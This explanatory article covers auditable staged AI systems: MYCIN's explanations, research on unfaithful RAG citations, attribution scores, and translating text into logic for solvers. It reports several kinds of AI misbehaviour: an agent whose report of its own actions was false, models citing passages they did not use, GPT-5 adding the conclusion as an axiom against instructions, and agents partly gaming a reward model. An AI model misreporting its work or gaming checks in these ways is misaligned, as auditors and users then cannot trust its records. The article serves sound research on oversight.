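# Staged AI systems that record retrieval, logic and assumptions for audit

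## What a staged system records

Some AI systems divide a decision into separate steps, called *stages*, each with a defined input and output. One stage fetches the facts and rules that bear on a question. Another puts them into a form that a computer can reason over, the system or a person supplies whatever the sources leave out, and a final stage derives the answer. The surrounding software keeps a record, called the *trace*, of what each stage received and produced for a given decision. A reviewer who doubts a decision can look in the trace for where it went wrong.

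The usual alternative is *end-to-end generation*, in which a single model goes from question to answer without separately defined stages. The model is now almost always a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. Such a model can write out its reasoning on the way to an answer. The model writes this text, called a *rationale*, whereas the surrounding software records a trace. "Knowledge-first" is a loose label for staged designs and has no technical definition. It roughly means that the system retrieves and settles on its facts and rules before it produces an answer.

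One reason to keep such records is accountability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for autonomous agents and defines it as the requirement that an agent's decisions and actions remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after a run.

The company Conjecture has a more ambitious safety motive. In late 2024 it proposed building "cognitive software", which developers would assemble from small, readable pieces, using as much ordinary code and as little neural network as the task allows. Conjecture argues that developers can now make a model more capable by adding data and computing power without learning anything about how it works. It also argues that engineers who understand each part of a system can predict its limits and find out who is responsible when it fails. Critics replied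 that developers often gain capability by giving up legibility, so they have an incentive not to build legible systems. Conjecture largely accepts this and treats it as a problem for governance. The proposal is a research agenda, and the company calls parts of it speculative.

### Explanations in MYCIN

The idea of inspecting a program's steps is much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from specialists. One of them, MYCIN, advised physicians on infectious diseases. Physicians could type WHY or HOW to see which rules had led the program to ask a question or reach a conclusion.

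*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts a physician to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal (to find the category of the organism), the facts it has already established about the organism, and the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, for one family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up to the goal above that one, and HOW moves down. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the result of a laboratory stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

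These replies came from a stored record called the "history tree". It had a node for every goal, and each node listed the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each one succeeded, and, if not, which condition failed. The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work by project members, the first version only displayed the current rule in programming code, and the team then realized that an English translation would partly justify the question to a physician.

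MYCIN could reach a conclusion only through its rules, so a record of the rules it applied showed what produced the conclusion. The record still left out a good deal, including the reasons for the rules. Clancey's 1983 article *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of the rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule is sound, because nobody had entered the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. It also could not justify the order in which it tried rules for a goal, since that was the order in which people had typed them in.

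### The division of labour

Experts had to write MYCIN's rules by hand, and the program processed questions using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some pattern matching. Language models remove much of that work. In a typical current design, the model handles language, a store holds the facts and rules, and a solver or an ordinary program derives the answer. A *solver* is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether logical formulas are consistent or follow from one another.

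*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged system for exploring disputes such as *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about the ownership of a baseball. The case file holds 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. A user can type a new rule in plain English, and a language model proposes a *formalization*, the translation of that text into logical formulas. Software rejects malformed proposals, and the user sees the exact formula before accepting it. A deterministic engine, not the language model, then works out which conclusions stand. Each assumption has a switch, and before a switch takes effect, the tool displays the conclusions that would change. Fixed templates generate the explanations, so the tool can explain a case without running a language model.

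*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) presents a system that writes investment briefings about companies in five Korean corporate groups. The system draws on 113 approved claims, each linked to its source, and the language model only phrases the answer. If the phrasing fails a check, a template program writes the answer instead. For every question, the system produces a briefing for the reader and a trace for internal review. The trace includes the company asked about, the state of each source, the identifiers of the selected claims, and the results of the final checks.

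### A refund with a missing date

An invented case shows what a trace can add. A shop refunds goods returned within 30 days of receipt. A customer ordered goods on 27 February 2026 and returned them on 31 March 2026, but the shop has no delivery date on file.

In symbols, the shop owes a refund if and only if *r* − *d* ≤ 30 days, where *d* is the date of receipt and *r* is the date of return. This rule and the two known dates are the *premises*, the statements that the derivation takes as given. Premises *entail* a conclusion if it must be true whenever they are, and these premises entail neither a refund nor a refusal. If the goods arrived on the day of the order, 32 days passed before the return and the shop owes no refund. If delivery took three days, the goods arrived on 2 March, 29 days passed and the shop owes a refund. The shop therefore owes a refund only if the goods arrived after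 28 February.

To answer at all, the system needs an *assumption*, a premise that no retrieved source states and that the system or a person supplies. Suppose it falls back on the order date, and an end-to-end model, given the same file, replies in one pass: "You returned the goods 32 days after you received them. This is outside our 30-day window, so we cannot offer a refund."

| Stage | Entry in the trace | Counterpart in the one-pass answer |
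|---|---|---|
| Sources | Returns policy: 30 days from receipt. Order date: 27 February 2026. Return date: 31 March 2026. Delivery date: none on file. | The 30-day window, with no source |
| Rule as logic | Refund if and only if *r* − *d* ≤ 30 days | None |
| Assumption | A1: *d* = 27 February 2026 (system default, no source) | None; "after you received them" reads as a fact |
| Derivation | 31 March − 27 February = 32 days; 32 > 30 | "32 days" |
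| Answer | No refund, given A1 | No refund |

The two answers agree, and the arithmetic is right in both. But a customer who reads the one-pass reply can't tell that the shop never knew when the goods arrived. A reviewer with the trace can see A1, change it to 2 March, and see the last two rows change. Assumption-based truth maintenance, a technique from the 1980s, automates this tracking of which results depend on which assumptions. The reviewer might also ask the carrier for the arrival date instead of relying on a guess.

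The one-pass reply is an invented example of a familiar behaviour. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests, where the user's intention is unclear, from underspecified requests like this one, where the problem is clear but information about the case is missing. A model can answer an underspecified request confidently by "silently assigning presumptive values to variables it never queried". In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two models received reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%.

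Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut the two rates to 0% and 6%, so the result is weaker evidence for staging than it first appears. A shop that only wanted to stop its model from inventing delivery dates could try that sentence first. Even with the added sentence, some answers overstated the material. Where the source gave consent as one example of a lawful basis, a model replied that explicit consent was necessary.

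A recorded assumption can still be a poor one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorted research agents' responses to underspecified queries into three groups: not noticing the gap, stating an assumption and continuing, and asking the user. Not noticing was the most common. Yet in three of four conditions, answer quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it did not notice the gap. Recording A1 is useful because it lets somebody find the assumption and challenge it.

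### Trace and rationale

A language model could also have written "assuming that the goods arrived on the day of the order" in its rationale, and the customer would have been better off. But a rationale is the model's own report, so even a good one does not replace a trace.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a deployed agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent reported searching the Montreal region, but the request it sent named Ashburn. Their remedy places logging programs between the agent and its tools, where the agent cannot alter them, and compares their logs with the agent's reports after each session. This catches false reports about actions but, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge, cannot verify the agent's stated reasons, because those exist only in the agent's own words.

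Some evidence also suggests that a model can write a rationale after it has settled on an answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens (word fragments) on average after its last change of answer. These results may not hold for larger models on harder problems, which may depend more on what they write. Still, they suggest that a fluent explanation alone is poor evidence of what produced an answer.

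*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists inputs, tool calls, outputs and "reasoning traces" together as things developers should log. This makes it easy to miss that software can record the first three independently of the model, while the reasoning usually comes from the model itself. An auditor should probably give the reasoning less weight for that reason.

### Four questions for an auditor

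An auditor who opens the refund trace may want to know whether the record is complete, whether each step is correct, whether the answer follows from the steps, and whether these steps determined the answer. A trace can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

Completeness depends partly on which fields the software stores. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that contains an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. The paper also proves that if a policy check needs a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, the check cannot be answered, however many events the log holds. For example, if the shop lets only staff supply a missing date, and the trace contains A1 but not its origin, the auditor cannot tell whether the system broke that rule.

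A step is *correct* if it is true or supported, whether or not the system relied on it. A1 is probably false, since goods seldom arrive on the day of the order. The formalization is also questionable, because the policy promises a refund within 30 days and "only if" adds an inference about later returns. Automatic checks may miss such errors. In tests by Ahn and Kim, all 109 expected references to claims led to an approved claim, but they note that this does not show the right claims were approved. Process supervision also targets the correctness of individual steps, by rewarding a model for each good step during training.

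Whether the answer follows is the easiest of the four questions to settle, because a solver can check it mechanically. The refusal follows from A1 and the rule, and would still follow if both were false.

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, also distinguish faithfulness from the soundness of the steps. They propose testing it with an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. In the refund case, the auditor would replace A1 with a receipt date of 2 March. If a language model writes the final letter to the customer and still refuses the refund, the derivation in the trace did not determine the decision. The trace would be unfaithful even if its delivery date and arithmetic were correct. The trace in the table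 may well have the opposite fault of faithfully recording a bad guess.

Staging helps here, but only for some of the stages. Where a solver derives the answer and the software passes it on unchanged, the record of the derivation is faithful for the same reason that MYCIN's was. That reason does not cover a language model's choice of premises. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue that when a system joins neural networks to symbolic reasoning, an explanation can be faithful to the symbolic computation and still leave unexplained how the network produced its symbols. They cite a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and that could learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. It would stop in the right places, and its derivations would be valid. The error would show up only if someone reused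 the same symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a person.

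## Retrieval and the record of sources

In the refund case, the first stage, which retrieves text, added the returns policy and the order record to the trace. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with numbered citations after its claims.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, used a fairly typical pipeline. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, added the article's title to the start of each, and indexed the passages by the words in them. For each question, they retrieved 30 passages using BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A slower neural model then reordered the 30, and the top five went to Command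 R+, a language model with 104 billion parameters. Command R+ predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations.

Ordinary software controls the search, so it can log most of this without relying on the model. It can store the exact query, the identifier, score and rank of each passage retrieved, and the five passages sent to the model. It also has to save the version of each source it retrieved, because sources change. Scores and ranks are worth keeping because they show which passages were narrowly excluded. If the clause that decides a case ranked sixth and the system sent the model only the top five, a reviewer can see the clause and why the model never received it.

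### What the log leaves out

A log of search results does not include relevant documents the search missed. Suppose the carrier had emailed the shop that it had left the parcel with a neighbour on 2 March. If the email is not in the index, or shares too few words with the query, the trace still reads "Delivery date: none on file".

To learn how often a search misses, someone has to check the documents independently. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Fact, Many Places* for questions about long reports and filings. A language model searched each document for every place that states a needed fact, and two human reviewers checked a sample. On 46 questions whose facts also appeared on another page, BM25 ranked the benchmark's official evidence first 19.6% of the time. Counting any page that states the fact raised this to 43.5%, so the search was much better than the official score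 suggested, but it still failed to rank adequate evidence first for more than half of these questions.

The log also cannot show which facts the model supplied itself. A model holds many facts in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it can answer from them without using the retrieved passages. The log establishes only that the model received five passages. The model writes the citations, so like a rationale, they are its own report of which passages it used.

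### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues were the first to state this problem clearly. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model can produce the same sentence, that Berlin is the capital of Germany, with the same supporting citation in two ways. It can take the fact from the document, or it can generate the fact from its training and then search for a passage that agrees, which they call *post-rationalization*.

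A model can cite a retrieved document but answer from memory. This matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, since they can check the document, but it matters when the source changes. If a shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, a model that was answering from memory may keep telling customers they have 30 days while citing the new policy.

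To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took short statements that Command R+ had cited, added them to other documents, and asked the questions again. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. This overstates what the test can establish, because 57% is how often the model cited documents altered to induce such citations, in the condition where it did so most. The experiment also had no control for how often the model would have cited those documents without the added statements.

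### The planting probe

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, five passages per question and required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, appended them to a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. They counted a hit if the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage.

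When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among the five passages.

The control is the same input without the planted words, and the attributable rate is the difference:

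Attr = *P*(cite | planted) − *P*(cite | control)

In the main version of the probe, removing the four planted words restores the original input exactly. The model always picks its most probable next word, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The control rate is therefore zero by construction. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate when they instead swapped in a passage from an unrelated question. Without the planted words, the models cited that passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

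The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. When any citation of the altered passage, anywhere in the answer, counted as a hit, the control rate was 100%, because the experimenters had chosen passages that the model already cited. Planting lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, which would look alarming without the control.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other groups had trained from the same base model. Those groups used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the agent when its final answer matches a reference. The table gives the attributable rates for the main version, in percent.

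| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training on correct answers did not make the citations detectably more faithful. Of the twelve comparisons with the base model, only one, R-Search on RAGTruth, was statistically significant, and there the agent did worse. Khan and Bhuyan had enough data to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so they may have missed a smaller improvement. The null result is not very surprising, because the rewards contain no term for citing the right passage.

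These are small models from a single family, and current systems are far larger. The agents also worked from fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

The meaning of a hit is also debatable. Once the words are in the plot summary, a model instructed to answer from the passages could cite the summary because it used it, and Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that they did not check a sample of hits by hand. They describe the result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. It seems safer to say that matching words can move about that many citations. A model might still have answered from memory when its citation stays in place, and a citation that moves might have been faithful before the words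 were planted.

### Changing the fact in the passages

A more direct way to detect answers from memory is to change the fact in the retrieved passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the model the same question again. The model gives the false value if it uses the passages and the original value if it answers from memory. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. When they dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it repeated its original answer, 1037, and cited two of the altered passages.

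Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. Within the Qwen family, this share mostly rose with model size. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

The rates depend heavily on the details of the edit. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when dates were moved by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they were moved by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably good judgement, so the smaller figure is probably the better estimate. An early version of the test left the true date visible in passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

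Abbas and colleagues also tried the standard automatic check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim. It separated remembered claims from the rest no better than chance. They attribute this to the model citing passages that agree with what it remembers. That explanation is sound for ordinary documents, but it does not fit their experiment. They had removed the claimed value from every passage, so a competent checker should have marked every remembered claim as unsupported. The result mainly shows that the checkers overlooked wrong numbers.

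Their best detector compares the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages. Most of the claims it flagged were sound. The detector measures whether the model could have answered from memory, not whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages on 191 of the 220 claims it could produce without any passages.

### How a model picks its citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the citation decision inside Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, from one run into the other. After each copy they measured whether the model leaned towards opening a citation bracket or ending the sentence.

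The decision to cite depended strongly on whether the document and the question named the same thing. When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked about the capital of Uganda, an early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the network carried a signal of the match to the same word in the question. Copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was worded identically in both. Many components in later layers also contributed. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the relevant components by 20%, the model produced more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out.

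The activations at the answer word were not among the most decisive for the model's citations. They should have been decisive if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the citation comes from a shallow process running in parallel with answering, which would explain why four pasted words can move a citation. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot rule out that the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

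### Leave-one-out testing

Another approach ignores the model's citations and measures the influence of each passage. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage *s* as

score(*s*) = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *s*)

Here *R* is the answer the model gave, *Q* the question and *C* the full set of passages. A high score means the answer becomes much less probable when the passage is removed. The test needs one extra run of the model for every passage. Liu and colleagues made the test up to 300 times faster by reusing computations, discarding unpromising paragraphs early, and using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one.

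The score is misleading when two passages state the same fact. Suppose the shop's 30-day rule appears in both its returns policy and its FAQ. The model's answer has a probability of 0.90 with both pages, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Each page then scores log 0.90 − log 0.88, or about 0.02, and appears irrelevant, although removing both pages together gives a score of 2.20.

Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by giving four models page images and text that contained both the official evidence and a copy of it, then covering up evidence. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered the official evidence, but not when they covered every copy. There were only 25 to 32 such answers per model, and the researchers had made sure a copy was present. Still, the problem is probably common in business documents, since 54% of the questions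 about financial reports in a broader sample had a copy of a required fact outside the official evidence.

Covering every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it does not show which copy the model read, and more elaborate scores do not settle that either. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, which average a passage's effect over all possible subsets of the others. In the refund example, each page would get 1.10, an even split of the total. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues propose a score that counts only the information a passage adds to the rest. In their view, if two people give the same directions to a café, the first should get the credit, but their formula gives both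 of two exact duplicates a score of zero.

A model's memory of a passage can act as another copy of it and lower the passage's attribution score. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared rankings of the same passages before and after a model was trained on some of the material. For Llama 3 8B, the before and after rankings from four attribution methods overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trinh and colleagues consider this a fault because they hold that a supporting passage still contributes when the model has also memorized it. But a lower score could be right for an auditor who wants to know what the model needed. In practice, a low score is hard to interpret because the passage may be irrelevant, duplicated or memorized.

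### Search agents and their reasoning

A search agent repeatedly reasons, sends a query and reads the results until it answers, so its trace has more places where one step can fail to match the next. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether each query followed from the reasoning before it and whether the next piece of reasoning used the search results. For Search-R1, 93.5% of queries on NQ followed from the reasoning. It was less reliable at using the results, with only 56.4% of its reasoning steps doing so properly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Another agent, DeSA-7B, was about as accurate as Search-R1 on HotpotQA, but only 25.6% of its queries followed from its reasoning.

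Xu and colleagues then trained an agent with their method, VERITAS, which adds a small reward for reasoning that uses the retrieved text. Averaged over seven question sets, the score for using retrieved text rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same model supplied the reward and scored the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to raise that model's scores. Xu and colleagues saw a clear case of this when they applied the reward from the start of training: the score reached 0.766, but accuracy fell back to 43.3%. Their "faithfulness" measures compare one text with another, so an agent could write reasoning that agrees with its search results and still take its answer from memory.

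### Rewards for citation

Several training methods reward citations directly, though mostly for being correct. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the cited snippet supports the statement. *MCite-RL* (2026), which works with page images, rewards an agent for narrowing its view while keeping the region that annotators marked as evidence. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage. The model must choose among papers it has retrieved, so it cannot invent one. But the correct answer is the source a human author chose, which doesn't show where a model got a claim of its own.

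Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, using their probe as a penalty during training. The training process would plant a few words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalize it if the citation moves. A model might just learn to ignore stray fragments at the end of a passage, so testing the trained model would require a different kind of edit, such as changing values, as Abbas and colleagues do.

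A designer can also take the choice of citation away from the model, as Ahn and Kim do in their briefing system. In the refund case, the software could attach the policy's identifier to the rule when it sends the text for translation into logic. The trace would then reliably show which passage the translating model received. It would not prove that the model took "30 days" from that passage, because 30 days is a common refund window and the model could supply it from memory. An auditor could check by changing 30 to 23 in a copy of the passage and running the translation again.

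## Translating text into logic

A solver needs formulas as input, so the next stage translates the retrieved text, such as a returns policy, into formulas. A language model usually writes them, in four steps. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) gives its models a toy problem with two premises, "The cat is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are nice", and asks whether the cat is nice.

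The model first chooses a name for each individual thing, here Cat, and a *predicate* for each property or relation, here Blue and Nice. It then translates the premises one at a time. The first becomes Blue(Cat). The second becomes ∀x (Blue(x) → Nice(x)), which reads "for all x, if x is blue, then x is nice". Next, the model translates the question into a statement to prove, Nice(Cat). Finally, software checks the syntax, for example that every name is declared and every bracket is closed. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. Formulas that pass go to the solver.

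The symbols ∀ ("for all"), ∃ ("there exists"), → ("if-then"), ∧ ("and") and ¬ ("not") can express many sentences about groups of things. "All A are B" becomes ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), "Some A are B" becomes ∃x (A(x) ∧ B(x)), and "No A are B" becomes ∀x (A(x) → ¬B(x)).

### Formulas that run and mean something else

Suppose the shop's policy also states that every damaged item qualifies for a refund. The shop's records show that a returned kettle is damaged and a returned lamp is not. The table gives one correct and three wrong translations of the policy sentence, and what a solver could conclude from each.

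| Translation | Formula | Meaning | Damaged kettle | Undamaged lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ∀x (Damaged(x) → Refund(x)) | Every damaged item qualifies | Refund | Undecided |
| Wrong direction | ∀x (Refund(x) → Damaged(x)) | Only damaged items qualify | Undecided | No refund |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (Damaged(x) ∧ Refund(x)) | At least one damaged item qualifies | Undecided | Undecided |
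| Dropped condition | ∀x Refund(x) | Everything qualifies | Refund | Refund |

All four formulas pass the syntax check. The last one also gives the right answer for the kettle, so a shop that tested its system only on damaged goods would not notice the error.

Developers therefore need to measure separately how many translations run and how many preserve the text's meaning. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate logic puzzles from AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the US law school admission test, into programs for a solver. With two rounds of repair based on error messages, 97.39% of the programs ran, but only 46.88% of those gave the right answer. Without repair, 87.83% ran and 41.09% of those were right. A third round of repair got slightly more programs to run, but the share of right answers among them fell to 37.33%. Error messages show that a program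 is malformed but contain no information about the puzzle's meaning.

Even the second figure is only a proxy for meaning. As with the kettle, a mistranslation can still lead to the right answer.

### Formalization gaming

When one model writes both the formulas and the proof, it could make the proof easy by writing convenient premises. Kim and colleagues call this *formalization gaming*. They define it as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof to succeed when a faithful translation, one that preserves the meaning of the text, would not. The definition depends only on the outcome, so nobody has to establish what the model intended.

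Kim and colleagues sort the possible errors into four groups:

- *Mistranslation* includes the wrong direction and the wrong quantifier. It also includes a wrong connective, negation, scope, predicate or entity, and arguments in the wrong order, such as "Ann owes Bob" for "Bob owes Ann".
- *Fabrication* means adding a premise that the text does not contain. In the extreme case, the model adds the conclusion itself.
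- *Omission* means leaving out a premise, or one condition of a premise.
- *Contradiction* means writing premises that cannot all be true. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so every proof then succeeds.

Earlier taxonomies came from studies of single sentences and mostly cover the first group. The other three groups matter more when a model has to translate a whole set of premises.

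Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from the FOLIO benchmark and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion that the model must judge true, false or uncertain. The models wrote in Lean 4, a language whose checker verifies every step of a proof but accepts any premise declared as an axiom. In the one-pass setup, a model wrote the axioms and the proof together. In the two-stage setup, it first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove, then received them with the original English in a second call and wrote the proof. The researchers ran every condition three times.

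They also tried to provoke gaming in the one-pass setup by telling the models to prove that a conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. A faithful translation of consistent premises can support at most one of these proofs. In a further version, they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and removed the example of a model admitting failure.

They found no systematic gaming in one-pass generation. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. When the models could choose their answer and chose "true" or "false", they were right 94% to 98% of the time. When told to prove something that did not follow, they mostly reported failure. The hint may have had some effect. Among the wrong answers the researchers examined, 17 of 49 had unfaithful translations with the hint, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

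Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced these counts by judging whether each translation was faithful. It rated the translation faithful for 95 of the 124 wrong answers, which is odd, because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer. Some of the benchmark's problems are faulty (Kim and colleagues found seven in FOLIO with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label), and others are ambiguous. The judge also misses errors, such as DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The result is decent evidence that blatant gaming is rare in one-pass generation, but weaker evidence that the translations are good.

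### What separating the stages exposed

The two-stage setup was less accurate for both models on both benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among outputs that compiled.

| Model | FOLIO, one pass | FOLIO, two stages | Multi-LogiEval, one pass | Multi-LogiEval, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.3 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 65.7 |

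The second call was supposed to leave the axioms unchanged, but GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions that the researchers analysed, 59 were the conclusion itself, 17 were common knowledge that the text did not state, 13 were invented and 12 created a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed proof attempts. On problems where it added an axiom in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others.

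Software can find these additions by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage, so a trace should store both versions. It could also prevent them by taking only the proof from the second call and attaching it to the stored axioms. Here, only an instruction in the prompt locked the axioms, and the second call had to return the complete file, so GPT-5's additions reached Lean. With the stored axioms, the affected runs would have ended without a proof, which is better for an auditor than a proof from an invented premise.

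DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors came in the translation, where comparing the stages cannot expose them. In one FOLIO problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule missing from the text: whoever won the most medals at the place where the games were held won the most medals at those games. GPT-5 treated the place and the event as separate, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported "uncertain", which counted as wrong on the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, identical to the conclusion, although it had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer counted as right, and the judge model found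 no fault.

Most human readers would make the same inference as DeepSeek-R1, so its answer is sensible. But the model made that inference while translating the text into logic, so the trace contains one premise and an identical conclusion, with no entry for the assumption that connects Tokyo to the Olympics.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the design may have encouraged fabrication, because the second stage could not send a poor translation back to the first. The translations also varied between runs. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 94% of FOLIO problems when it worked in one pass, but on only 72% when it worked in two stages. One premise, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts", became a "there exists" formula in one run and a "for all" formula in another. The lower accuracy therefore applies to this pipeline, and a two-stage system with better communication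 between its stages might do better.

### Translating there and back

Reversing a translation is one way to check it when there is no correct answer to compare it with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then searches for a situation in which one formula holds and the other does not. If none exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

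The system was tested on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first attempt, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the body of law. When a rule failed, a model judged which of the three translations was wrong, and the system repaired that translation and regenerated any that came after it. This raised the pass rate to between 78.9% and 85.7%.

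GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing faults in its own pipeline. It identified the first translation as the source of the fault in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. The prompt included an instruction to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 selected the first translation far less often. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 90.7% of the traffic rules and 94.7% of the wildlife rules passed.

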